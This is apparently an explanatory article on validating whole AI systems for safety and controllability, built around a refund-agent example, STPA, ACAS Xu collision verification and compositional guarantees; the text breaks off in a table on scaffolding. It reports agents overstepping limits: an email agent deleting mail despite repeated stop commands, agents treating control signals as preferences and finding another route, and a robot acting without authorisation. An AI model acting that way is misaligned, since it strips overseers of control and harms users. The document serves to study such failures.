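# Validating the safety and controllability of whole AI systems

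## What is claimed when a whole AI system is called safe or controllable?

System-level validation tests an AI system as people will use it, with its model, software, safeguards and human staff working together. It differs from component testing, which examines one part, such as a model, a filter or a stop command, in isolation. The difference has become more important with the spread of agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. An agent that can send money or delete files can do harm through those actions, and whether anyone can prevent that harm depends on much besides the model.

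A company that calls a whole AI system safe or controllable is making a claim about a combination of parts. Testing the claim requires knowing which parts the system includes, which property the company means, and in what circumstances that property should hold.

### From the model to the organisation

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looking for a clear boundary between the two terms. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and an architecture (the structure that combines them). They define a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The capacity to act belongs to the system. For example, a game-playing model produces probabilities for the possible moves, and the software around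 it makes the move.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but does not count as a system on its own. The European Commission treats agents as systems because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface.

A component is any part that engineers can test separately, whether or not it uses AI. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a self-parking car. Testing the car's object-recognition model does not establish that the car is safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

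People are part of the system too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour the parts alone do not. Their joint technical specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), adds that a complete system includes the documentation, services and personnel it needs to operate. The wider organisation around the system sets its rules, staffs it and decides when to upgrade it. Often several organisations share these jobs. Xia and Zhu distinguish the producer of an AI technology from the deployer who makes a system available to users, and a producer's internal tests tend to leave the deployer out.

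### The refund agent

The running example is a company's AI agent that pays customer refunds. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a working version and reports how it handled a simulated workload of 200 refund requests. The agent had access to email, customer records, the refund policy and a payment service, and it proposed 847 actions. The software around it allowed 423 of them, about half, refused 312 as violations of policy, and passed 112 to a human because the amounts were above a threshold.

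The refund agent in the following sections has these parts:

| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| Model | Reads the customer's message and proposes the next action |
| Instructions | State the refund policy and the agent's role |
| Scaffold | Splits up the task, calls tools and passes their results back to the model |
| Tools | Connect the agent to email, customer records and the payment service |
| Filter | Screens messages for fraud and manipulation |
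| Payment limit | Blocks any refund above $500 that lacks a human's approval |
| Monitor | Checks the sequence of actions and raises an alarm |
| Human approver | Decides on refunds above the limit |
| Stop control | Lets a supervisor suspend the agent |
| Log | Records requests, actions, approvals and payments |

Some engineers call the scaffold a harness. According to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it runs a repeating cycle of gathering context, taking an action, and observing the outcome.

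*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a hard ceiling on what a customer-facing agent may do by itself, separate from a kill switch. The kill switch responds to a drop in the model's confidence, while the ceiling applies however confident the model is. The paper also proposes a second ceiling, on the total over a period of time. Without it, a limit of $500 on each payment would still allow three payments of $400 to the same customer.

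A system's configuration is the exact versions of its model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. Small changes to it can have large effects. In *Intent-Driven Computing*, developers replayed their agent's recorded proposals after changing only one safeguard, raising the refund limit from $500 to $1,000. The system then allowed 89 of the 312 proposals it had originally refused.

### Verification and validation

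NASA's systems engineering guidance distinguishes between verifying and validating a finished product. Verification shows that the product complies with each of its written requirements, the statements that contain the word "shall", while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

Suppose the company has written this requirement: "The payment tool shall reject any refund above $500 that has no recorded approval." An engineer verifies it by submitting refunds of $499, $500 and $501, with and without approvals, and checking the results. For validation, the company has to find out whether a $500 limit, with ordinary staff approving refunds on a busy day, prevents the losses it fears while customers still get what they are owed. A system can pass every verification test and still fail validation because the requirement was wrong or incomplete.

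*Intent-Driven Computing* provides a clear example of verification. It compared the decisions of the running software with those of a formal specification on more than 70,000 random combinations of actions, policies and circumstances. The comparison exposed a bug early on that conventional unit tests could not detect, and the final count of disagreements was zero. However many random inputs were used, this method could not show whether the refund policy was a good one.

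Both questions apply to parts as well as to whole systems, but some answers can come only from the whole system. NASA recommends a final round of end-to-end tests, which run complete operational scenarios across the connected systems, on the actual flight hardware in its flight configuration where possible. NASA uses "demonstration" narrowly, to mean a basic confirmation that a product can do something, with less detailed data than a test provides. Here, a system-level demonstration of an AI system means any evidence from the assembled system, in a stated configuration and under stated operating conditions, that a property holds. Operating conditions are the users, tasks, environment and load that the claim covers.

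### What controllability means

ISO/IEC define controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human or another agent external to the AI. The refund agent's supervisor can be a controller, as can a separate program that suspends payments when the monitor raises an alarm. ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the AI's function and one that makes control possible.

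To be controllable, a system must show the controller enough of its state to be controlled, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Either condition can fail alone. For example, an agent might pay the same customer over and over. If the supervisor's screen shows only the number of open requests, the supervisor has no reason to press the stop control, even if it works. If the screen shows every payment but the stop command waits in a queue behind 300 refund requests, the supervisor can see the repeated payments but can't stop them until the agent reaches the command.

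A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control. It can be a function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The refund agent's control points include the stop control, the approver's accept-or-reject button and the permission that gives the agent access to the payment service. These have different effects. The agent can still answer customers after the payment permission is withdrawn, while stopping the agent doesn't withdraw the permission, so whatever starts next can still use it.

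*Transfer of control* is the handover of control points from one controller to another. When the monitor raises an alarm, for example, the power to approve payments might pass from software to the supervisor. The handover changes who can alter the agent's behaviour, but does not itself alter that behaviour. ISO/IEC note that uncertainty can arise on both sides during a transfer. Payments may go unchecked for a few seconds if the supervisor believes the software is still checking them after it has released control.

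A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system that is switched off is not necessarily in a safe state. For example, the refund agent's program might end just after it sends a $300 order to the payment service and before it logs the order. The supervisor cannot tell whether the customer has the money, and an agent that restarts from the log may pay again. TS 8200 classifies uncertain states as unsafe, so this agent has stopped in an unsafe state. A better design would treat the payment and the log entry as one operation that happens entirely or not at all.

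An *out-of-control state* is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible control instructions. The refund agent enters this state if it loses its connection to its stop control and other control points but can still reach the payment service. ISO/IEC list communication failures, limited resources and security problems among the possible causes, so a system can go out of control without any fault in its model.

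### Behaviour, obedience and written policy

Good average behaviour shows what a system usually does, but not what a controller could do when the system does something else. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this difference on a task much like the running example. Someone asked a support agent for an immediate refund of $1,200, but the support role's limit was $500. The correct response was to pay nothing and refer the request to a human. The experimenters ran six models ten times each under several arrangements.

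Pass rate alone would favour the arrangement that had no enforced refund limit. In that arrangement, a coordinating agent handed work to specialist agents. It responded correctly in 57 of 60 runs, but nothing in its software would have blocked a payment of $1,200. In another arrangement, an authorisation layer outside the model enforced a $500 limit, and no refund above that amount went through. The response was correct in only 48 of 60 runs. In nine of the others, the agent paid $500 although the customer had never agreed to accept that instead of $1,200, and in three it did not complete the referral.

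The experiment has weaknesses as evidence that the limit works. Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, the company whose design they were testing, and they used a simulated version of its authorisation layer. They report that the ceiling held in all 60 runs, but an agent tried to exceed it in only one, so the direct evidence of blocking is a single refusal. The nine unwanted payments all complied with the limit, so the limit met its specification even though the system did not do what the customer needed.

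A model's readiness to follow instructions also does not guarantee that people can control the system. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email inbox and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox, but that in the real one the agent began deleting her mail and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that Yue had repeatedly told the agent to stop. By Yue's account, the agent had lost the original instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long history so the model can keep working with it.

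The instruction to ask first and the later commands to stop were both text, and they could work only if the model acted on them. Yue stopped the model by ending the program on the host computer, which worked whether or not the model followed instructions. Yue could do this only because the computer was within running distance.

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026), which argues that aligned models are not necessarily controllable, describes a similar pattern in a benchmark of risky tasks. Agents often treated control signals as conversational preferences. They acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another route to the same end. Li and colleagues require more than obedience: a controller should be able to reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain the system while it runs, and the system should keep its ordinary usefulness when no control signal is present. The last requirement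 rules out an agent that halts at every request, which would be easy to control but useless.

A written policy has the same weakness as an instruction when no mechanism enforces it. In a further experiment, Stettler and colleagues used the same company policy for a service outage in every run and told every agent to look it up. The policy required the agent to open a ticket, offer an extension and then offer a service credit before paying a refund. Without enforcement, agents with direct access to all tools paid too early in 9 of 30 runs, and the specialist agents did so in 18 of 30. When the experimenters added a software rule to the first arrangement that rejected out-of-order refunds, early refunds fell to zero. Complete success rose from 20 runs to 27 because most agents whose refunds were rejected went back and finished the missing steps.

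### What governance properties add

A system can do no harm and still be impossible to direct or to hold to account. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark design for robots and other physical agents, illustrates this with a hypothetical kitchen robot that has to fetch a mug. The mug is out of sight, and the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open a nearby cabinet that holds fragile items. One robot opens the cabinet without asking, finds the mug and delivers it. Another asks, receives approval after 1.2 seconds, and then does the same. Both complete the task and nothing breaks, so a score for task success or accidents would rank them equally, even though one of the first robot's four actions was unauthorised.

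Governance properties let people direct a system and account for what it did. For the refund agent, four of them matter most.

- Enforced permissions mean that the agent can use only the tools and customer records that its current task allows, even when a forbidden one would help.
- Auditability means that someone can reconstruct from the log who asked for a payment, which checks ran and who approved it. *Intent-Driven Computing* shows a practical benefit, because its developers could replay actions under a new limit only with a complete record of them.
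- Recovery means that after a fault, such as a payment service that stops responding, the agent returns to a safe state without paying twice or skipping an approval.
- Validity after an upgrade means that the other properties survive a new model or a new version of a tool. A payment tool that begins to report amounts in cents could make a limit of 500 block every refund above five dollars.

These properties can conflict with performance. Qin and colleagues accept that a well-governed system may sometimes complete fewer tasks, but they also refuse to reward a system for rejecting everything. They add the time a human override takes to have effect, which is equally a part of controllability.

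### Turning "it can be shut down" into a testable claim

The claim "the refund agent can be shut down" can be proved false only if it specifies a property, a configuration, the operating conditions, a permitted failure rate and a time limit. Without these, a developer could defend it after almost any test result, even if the agent's program ended while its queued payments continued, the stop worked under light load but never at full load, or the stop took four minutes.

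Existing practice supplies some of these. Each test scenario in *EmbodiedGovBench* specifies the task, the available capabilities, the policy in force, the robot's physical form, the software versions, the kind of supervision and the schedule of disturbances. ISO/IEC's two conditions supply the property but no time limit or failure rate, so the company has to choose those itself.

| Element | What the company must settle for the refund agent |
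|---|---|
| Property | A stop command leads to a safe state: no new payments, and none left half finished |
| Configuration | Listed versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Operating conditions | Up to 200 open requests, including times when the payment service is slow |
| Permitted failure rate | At most one failure in 1,000 stop commands |
| Time limit | Ten seconds from the supervisor's command to the safe state |

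Written out, the claim becomes: *In the listed configuration, with up to 200 open requests and with the payment service at normal or reduced speed, a stop command from the supervisor on duty brings the refund agent to a safe state within ten seconds. In that state the agent starts no new payment, each payment already under way has either gone through in full or not at all, and the log shows which. At most one command in 1,000 fails to achieve this.*

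The numbers are illustrative, but a company can derive real ones from the loss it will accept. If the agent can make at most *r* payments a second, each of at most *c* dollars, then the company can lose up to *r* × *c* × *t* dollars during a stop that takes *t* seconds. At one payment a second and $500 a payment, a ten-second stop can lose up to $5,000. This calculation holds only if the limits on payment size and rate both work, so a claim about the stop control also depends on those two parts of the system.

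The claim should specify the unit of its failure rate equally carefully. One failure in 1,000 stop commands is a very different claim from one failure in 1,000 refunds, because a company may process thousands of refunds for every stop command it issues. The claim should also define when timing starts and ends. A developer who starts timing when the agent receives the command leaves out any delay in delivering it, which may be the problem.

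Outsiders can seldom find all this information in public sources. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agent products, with 45 items of information on each. Its compilers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were most common in the items on how agents interact with the systems around them and in those on safety, evaluation and impact.

Even the full claim covers only what happens after the supervisor gives the command. The earlier steps need separate claims, each with its own conditions and failure rate: that the monitor detects a run of bad refunds, that the alarm reaches someone with the authority to act, and that this person decides in time. To say that its refund agent *will* be stopped before it does serious damage, the company needs all of these claims to hold on the same occasion. Developers can join such claims in an assurance case, a structured argument that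 links them to evidence and assumptions.

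## Why can a system fail when every part has passed its tests?

Suppose the company lowers the refund agent's payment limit to $100 so that no customer's case will cost more than that without a human's approval. It also runs two copies of the agent, one for email and one for the chat window on its website. A customer whose parcel arrived damaged writes to both. The email agent finds that the policy allows a refund of $100 and sends the order to the payment tool, which accepts it because the amount is within the limit. The chat agent does the same a moment later, so the customer receives $200 in total.

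Every part met its specification. The payment tool allowed two payments of $100, as its requirement permits. Both agents applied the policy correctly, and the log recorded each payment accurately. If an engineer repeated every component test, all of them would pass. The system failed because the requirement capped each payment rather than the total for a case, and the two limits are equivalent only when one agent handles each case.

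One repair is to make each agent read the log before it pays. This works when the customer's messages arrive a few minutes apart. If they arrive together, both agents can read the log before either has paid, find no payment recorded, and pay. An engineer who tests the repaired agent with only one copy running will never see this failure.

### Safety as a property of the system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based a general theory of accidents on cases like this. *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her work, quotes the central claim of her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

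Engineers commonly divide a system into components, examine each one separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, accept that this works for some properties, such as the weight of a complex object, which is the sum of the weights of its pieces. In general, though, the method depends on four conditions, and the two refund agents meet none of them.

- *Each component operates independently.* What the chat agent should pay depends on what the email agent has already paid.
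- *A component acts the same alone as in the whole.* Alone, the chat agent pays each case once. Next to the email agent, it pays some cases a second time.
- *There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.* A customer who gets a quick refund through one channel may try the other, so one payment can bring about the next request.
- *Engineers can examine interactions in pairs and combine the results.* Each agent works correctly with the payment tool. The overpayment appears only when both agents and the tool run together.

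Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft, in similar terms. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors on the legs detected the ground. These sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software had no reason to be running at that stage. However, the software engineers had made it start early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

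In a milder case, an anti-theft device brought a car ferry system in Washington State to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with the device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car parked on a moving ferry does. The rental cars could not drive off in port, so the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. The device worked as designed, but its designers had not considered that the cars might travel by ferry.

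Arguably, the requirements failed in both cases. Leveson and Thomas largely agree, since they blame flaws in the engineering process that led to flawed designs, but they use "failure" only for a component that does not meet its specification. Either way, verification against the written requirements cannot reveal what those requirements omit. The lander's missing requirement concerned the legs and the software together, so only someone looking at both was likely to write it.

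### Listing unsafe control actions

Leveson's method for finding such gaps is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something has to keep the system's behaviour within stated constraints. The analyst looks for ways that control could go wrong.

The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as money paid out without cause. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as "refunds on a case exceed $100 without a human's approval". "The payment tool breaks" is not a hazard in this sense, because it refers to one component and would steer the analysis towards breakdowns. Inverting the refund hazard gives the constraint that refunds on a case must not exceed $100 without a human's approval.

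Next, the analyst draws the control structure, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. The supervisor is above the two agents, which are above the payment tool. Leveson and Thomas note that the drawing alone can make a flaw obvious. Here, the chat agent needs to know about the email agent's payments to decide whether to pay, but no arrow carries that information to it.

The analyst then considers how each command could produce a hazard. Thomas (2013) distinguishes four ways, which the following table shows for two commands in the refund system.

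| Type of unsafe control action | An agent's command "pay refund" | The supervisor's command "suspend agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | A customer with a valid claim receives nothing | Both agents keep paying because the supervisor sees no alarm |
| Given when it is unsafe | The agent pays a case that the other agent has already refunded | The agent halts between a payment and its log entry |
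| Given too early or too late | The agent pays before anyone confirms the damage | The command takes effect after the queued payments have gone out |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent repeats the order after the payment service has accepted it | The suspension lapses when the program restarts |

Last, the analyst looks for causes. The chat agent might refund a case that the email agent has already refunded. This could happen because no feedback path exists, the log entry arrives late, the model files the message under a new case number, or the connection to the log breaks. Only the broken connection is a component failure in the ordinary sense. The analyst can turn each cause into a test of the assembled system, such as sending two messages about the same case within one second.

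Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. The comparison deserves some caution because they are leading advocates of STPA and cite presentations at its own workshops as evidence. STPA produces a list of ways the system could go wrong, but the company still has to find out whether its system actually fails in those ways, and no step in the method shows that the list is complete.

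### Why reliable parts remain necessary

Component tests are still necessary. If a bug in the payment tool lets through a refund of $1,000, coordination between the agents will not protect the company. *System safety* (2018) quotes a passage in which Leveson states that her model still includes accidents that begin with a component failure. Component tests are also quick to repeat, and a failed one points the engineer to the faulty part, whereas an unexplained $200 refund could have come from almost anywhere in the system.

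Leveson argues in the same commentary, however, that improving one subsystem can worsen the performance of the whole system. For example, if the company doubles the speed of the payment tool, twice as much money can leave the account before a stop command takes effect.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends that, for systems with machine-learned parts, engineers study those parts in detail and also examine the whole system for risks that arise from interactions. It warns that the detailed study alone may miss the interactions.

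After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that a change in one quickly affects the others. He thought extra safety devices only add complexity, so nobody should build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, concede that extra safety devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But they reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control does this by dividing the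 airspace into sectors and strictly controlling handovers between them. The refund company could do something similar by sending all messages about one order to the same agent. This would remove the interaction that caused the overpayment, and the company would no longer have to test all the ways two agents could interfere with each other.

### The ACAS Xu collisions

ACAS Xu, a system for preventing mid-air collisions involving unmanned aircraft, is a more exact example. Every second, it issues one of five advisories: turn left or right weakly (1.5 degrees per second), turn left or right strongly (3 degrees per second), or carry on. An early design kept the advisories in a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need only 5 megabytes. Each network has six layers of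 50 neurons. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

These networks became a popular test case for software that proves properties of neural networks. Most of this work has covered open-loop properties, which relate a single input to a single output. One of them, φ3, requires a network to order a turn if the other aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching. It does not cover how the aircraft moves after the order, or what the system orders a second later. In the closed loop, each order changes the aircraft's path, the new positions become the next input, and the cycle repeats until the aircraft have passed each other or collided. A turn can satisfy φ3 and still come too late or lead the wrong way.

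In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the closed loop safe. They assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Real conditions would be much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these. Each encounter had to begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, which is outside the system's range. An encounter counted as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

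Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible near-collisions into small cells by position, speed, heading and latest advisory. Their first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the networks would really have issued the advisory in question.
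4. They repeated the process from the states they had kept. If none remained, no encounter could end in that cell. If one lay beyond 60,760 feet, they had a complete path from an ordinary start to a near-collision.

The third step requires a finite number of states, so they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. Whenever the search found a path to a near-collision, they replayed it on the original networks without the rounding.

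The search usually needed less than a minute to find a path, and the original networks produced near-collisions too. In one, the system's own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks order a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still pass within about 310 feet of each other. In another, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the slow aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks then order a right turn that takes the slow aircraft back into that path, and about a minute after the start the two are 254 feet apart. Without the collision-avoidance system, they would have missed each other. φ3 never applies in this encounter because the intruder is never directly ahead.

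A near-collision with a much slower intruder seems to have arisen at an interface. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, a tiny movement makes it jump from one end of that range to the other. At that moment the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. The angle was correct before and after the jump, so a check of the geometry alone would have found no error.

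Testing the whole system at random would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude. Each batch contained 17 near-collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch. In all 150 million encounters at equal altitude, no near-collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

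They then looked for narrower conditions in which the system would be safe. With the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that no near-collision could occur. The proof makes the same ideal assumptions, covers a version of the system that works with rounded inputs, and checks for collisions only once a second. Few unmanned aircraft reach these speeds, which are around the speed of sound. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a near-collision.

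The networks belonged to an early prototype, so the result does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. Sheikhi and Bak point out in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) that no version could be safe in all circumstances, because a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the aircraft will catch it whatever the system advises. They thought at the time that verification tools could not yet check the full closed loop with the original networks, and proposed a series of easier problems as intermediate goals.

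### When guarantees about parts add up

Bak and Tran had to analyse the networks and the aircraft's motion together because φ3 and similar properties are too weak to imply safety. With stronger statements about the parts, engineers can sometimes derive a property of the whole without testing every combination. The standard form of this reasoning is the *assume-guarantee rule*:

*If part 1 guarantees G1 under assumption A, and part 2 guarantees G2 under G1, then the pair guarantees G2 under A.*

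In any run of the pair where A holds, part 1 ensures G1, and because G1 holds, part 2 ensures G2. This proof doesn't depend on how either part works inside, so different teams can build and check the two parts.

The rule can fix the refund system. Suppose the company adds a ledger, a small conventional program that both agents must get approval from before they pay. The ledger checks how much of a case's $100 remains and reserves the new amount in a single operation, so two agents can't both find the full amount available. The company also changes the payment tool so that it pays only with an approval from the ledger and accepts each approval only once.

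| Element of the rule | In the refund system |
|---|---|
| Assumption A | Every request carries the number of the case to which it really belongs |
| Part 1 | The ledger |
| Guarantee G1 | The ledger's approvals for any one case add up to at most $100 |
| Part 2 | The payment tool |
| Guarantee G2 | No case receives more than $100 through the payment tool |

Engineers can test or prove each guarantee separately, and the rule then yields G2 for the pair. The conclusion holds for two agents or fifty, even if they propose absurd refunds. But it depends on the exact wording of G2. If someone later gives the agents a tool for issuing gift vouchers, G2 remains true while customers receive more than $100 in value.

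### Where a language model breaks the premises

Assumption A is the weak point. The agent's language model chooses case numbers after reading the customer's message. If the customer describes the same damaged parcel in different words, the model may open a second case, and the ledger will then approve $100 for each. Both programs meet their specifications, but A is false, so the rule's guarantee no longer holds.

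One solution is to get the number from a source other than the model. If conventional software looks up the order in the sales records and the ledger keeps its totals by order, the limit no longer depends on the model. This works because a spending limit can be written as a rule about numbers. The same approach can't settle whether the customer deserves a refund, because someone or something has to read the message to judge that. For that decision, the company would need a guarantee about the model itself, which is hard to get for several reasons.

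First, nobody can write down a learned component's guarantee in full. A conventional component has a written functional specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component has a set of training examples instead, which never covers every possible input. Formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing. Tests can show that a model judged 990 of 1,000 sample claims correctly, but the rule requires a guarantee that holds for every input that satisfies the assumption.

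The assumption is just as hard to state. A test set might support the claim that the model judges refunds well "for ordinary customer messages", but no program can check whether the next message is ordinary. A detector for unusual messages would be another learned component with its own errors. The National Academies add that developers cannot check before deployment whether the unusual cases they tested represent those the system will encounter.

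The model may also behave differently inside the system than it did alone. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) notes that an agent's memory changes as it works, so its response to a message depends on what came before. The paper also notes that the model relies on the wording of a tool's description as an unwritten contract, and that this wording can change without notice. If the supplier of the payment tool rewrites one sentence of its description, the refund agent may start to use the tool differently, even though neither the model nor the tool's code has changed. How much of a model's test performance carries over to the system around it therefore has to be measured.

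Finally, two guarantees can each depend on the other. Suppose the refund agent's developers say that no refund goes out without a receipt, provided that the human approver rejects requests without one. The approver's manager says the same, provided that the agent forwards only requests with a receipt. Both statements are true even if neither the agent nor the approver ever checks for a receipt. The rule avoids this circularity because its chain starts from A, which does not depend on either part. With language models, the circularity is easy to overlook because an agent's output often returns to it later as a log entry, a stored memory or a colleague's reply.

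### Properties that no single run can show

Some kinds of property do not carry over from the parts to the whole system, even when the premises are perfect. The limit of $100 per case is a property of single runs, since one log is enough to show a violation. Properties of single runs carry over well because each part of a connected system still does only what it could have done alone, so if all of that is acceptable, whatever the part does inside the system is acceptable too.

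Secrecy is different. To decide whether an outsider can learn a secret, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the secret had been different. A small example shows how two parts that each keep a secret can reveal it together. Suppose a screening program holds a confidential flag, which is 1 if a customer is under investigation for fraud and 0 if not. It works with an archive program. Each program tosses a coin and sends the other one confidential note if the coin lands heads. At the end of the day, each publishes a single word:

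- The screening program adds the flag to the number of notes it sent and received, and publishes whether the total is odd or even.
- The archive adds up only the notes it sent and received, and publishes whether that total is odd or even.

Neither word reveals anything by itself. The screening program's coin makes "odd" and "even" equally likely whatever the flag is, and the archive's coin makes them equally likely whatever notes reach it. But both programs counted the same notes, so the flag is 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who reads both words learns the secret, even though each program would pass its own secrecy test.

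In the late 1980s, the computer security researcher Daryl McCullough published a construction of this kind in work on computers that handle several levels of classified information. McCullough showed that two systems can each meet a widely used definition of secure information flow but fail to meet it once connected. McCullough also defined a stricter property that survives connection, so whether the problem arises depends on which definition the designers choose. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later placed such cases in a general theory. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Judging secrecy requires considering all of a system's runs together, and Clarkson and Schneider named properties of this type *hyperproperties*.

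To check that its two agents do not reveal fraud investigations, a company therefore has to send the same messages many times with the flag on and with it off, and compare everything a customer could see from both agents together. Reading individual conversations for leaks is not enough. Claims about rates are also about sets of runs, so a single failed stop command does not refute the claim that at most one in 1,000 fails. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently.

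### What researchers have tested so far

Mirto and colleagues based their points about memory and tool descriptions on a systematic mapping study, which reviews a field by sorting and counting its publications. They searched five databases for work from January 2019 to March 2026 on validating agents and similar autonomous systems, screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers. They describe five mismatches between classical software testing and how agents behave.

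| Mismatch | Assumption in classical testing | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | The same complaint can lead to different tool calls |
| Decomposition | Tests of components and of a limited set of interactions support claims about the system | Failures often arise between the model, memory, tools, users and other agents |
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements as explicit rules for inputs and outputs | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context |
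| Environment | Stable test conditions can represent real use | Outside services, data and people change and react |
| Time | Developers establish correctness before release | Memory, updates and new workflows change behaviour afterwards |

The middle column simplifies classical testing, as Mirto and colleagues acknowledge. Experienced software engineers have never assumed that working components guarantee a working system, and engineers of aircraft and industrial machinery have long tested for changing environments. Mirto and colleagues still recommend the older methods of testing components that have stable inputs and outputs, running contract tests at the interfaces, and injecting faults into tool responses and messages between agents.

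Behaviour, meaning whether an agent does its task competently and consistently, was the main subject of 105 papers. Another 61 dealt mainly with safety, 47 with systems of several agents, 35 with regulation and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. Two thirds of the papers (66.8%) used simulated environments and about a fifth used real ones. In 72.5%, no human took part in the system under study. A company whose refund agent relies on an approver and a supervisor will therefore find few studies of a similar arrangement.

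These figures count papers without grading their evidence, so 14 papers on validity over time could offer better evidence than a hundred on behaviour. One reviewer selected the papers. A second reviewer independently assigned each paper's main subject and agreed in 226 of 262 cases, but nobody double-checked the entries on simulation and human involvement. The field is also very young, with 209 of the papers dating from 2025 or later. Seven of the 53 older papers dealt mainly with validity over time, a much larger share than among the newer ones, so the topic's small share overall partly reflects the recent surge of work on the behaviour of language-model agents.

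Mirto and colleagues suggest measures for systems of several agents, including duplicated actions, the fault that cost the refund company an extra $100. Of the 47 papers mainly about such systems, 36 contributed benchmarks, which score agents on a set of tasks. Ten contributed monitors that check a system while it runs, and none contributed an assurance case.

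## How well do tests of a model alone predict the behaviour of the system built around it?

The refund company can look up the model's scores on safety benchmarks long before it has a working agent. Developers usually produce these scores by sending each test question straight to the model and grading the answer. But in the agent, the model will run inside a scaffold, use tools and perhaps work with other agents. Researchers have measured how much these conditions change a model's behaviour, and the effects range from almost nothing to a fall of 84 percentage points in how often a model refuses harmful requests.

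### The same questions through three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, which tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user states), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

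| Arrangement | How it works | Answers scored as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question in one step | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator | 75.1% |
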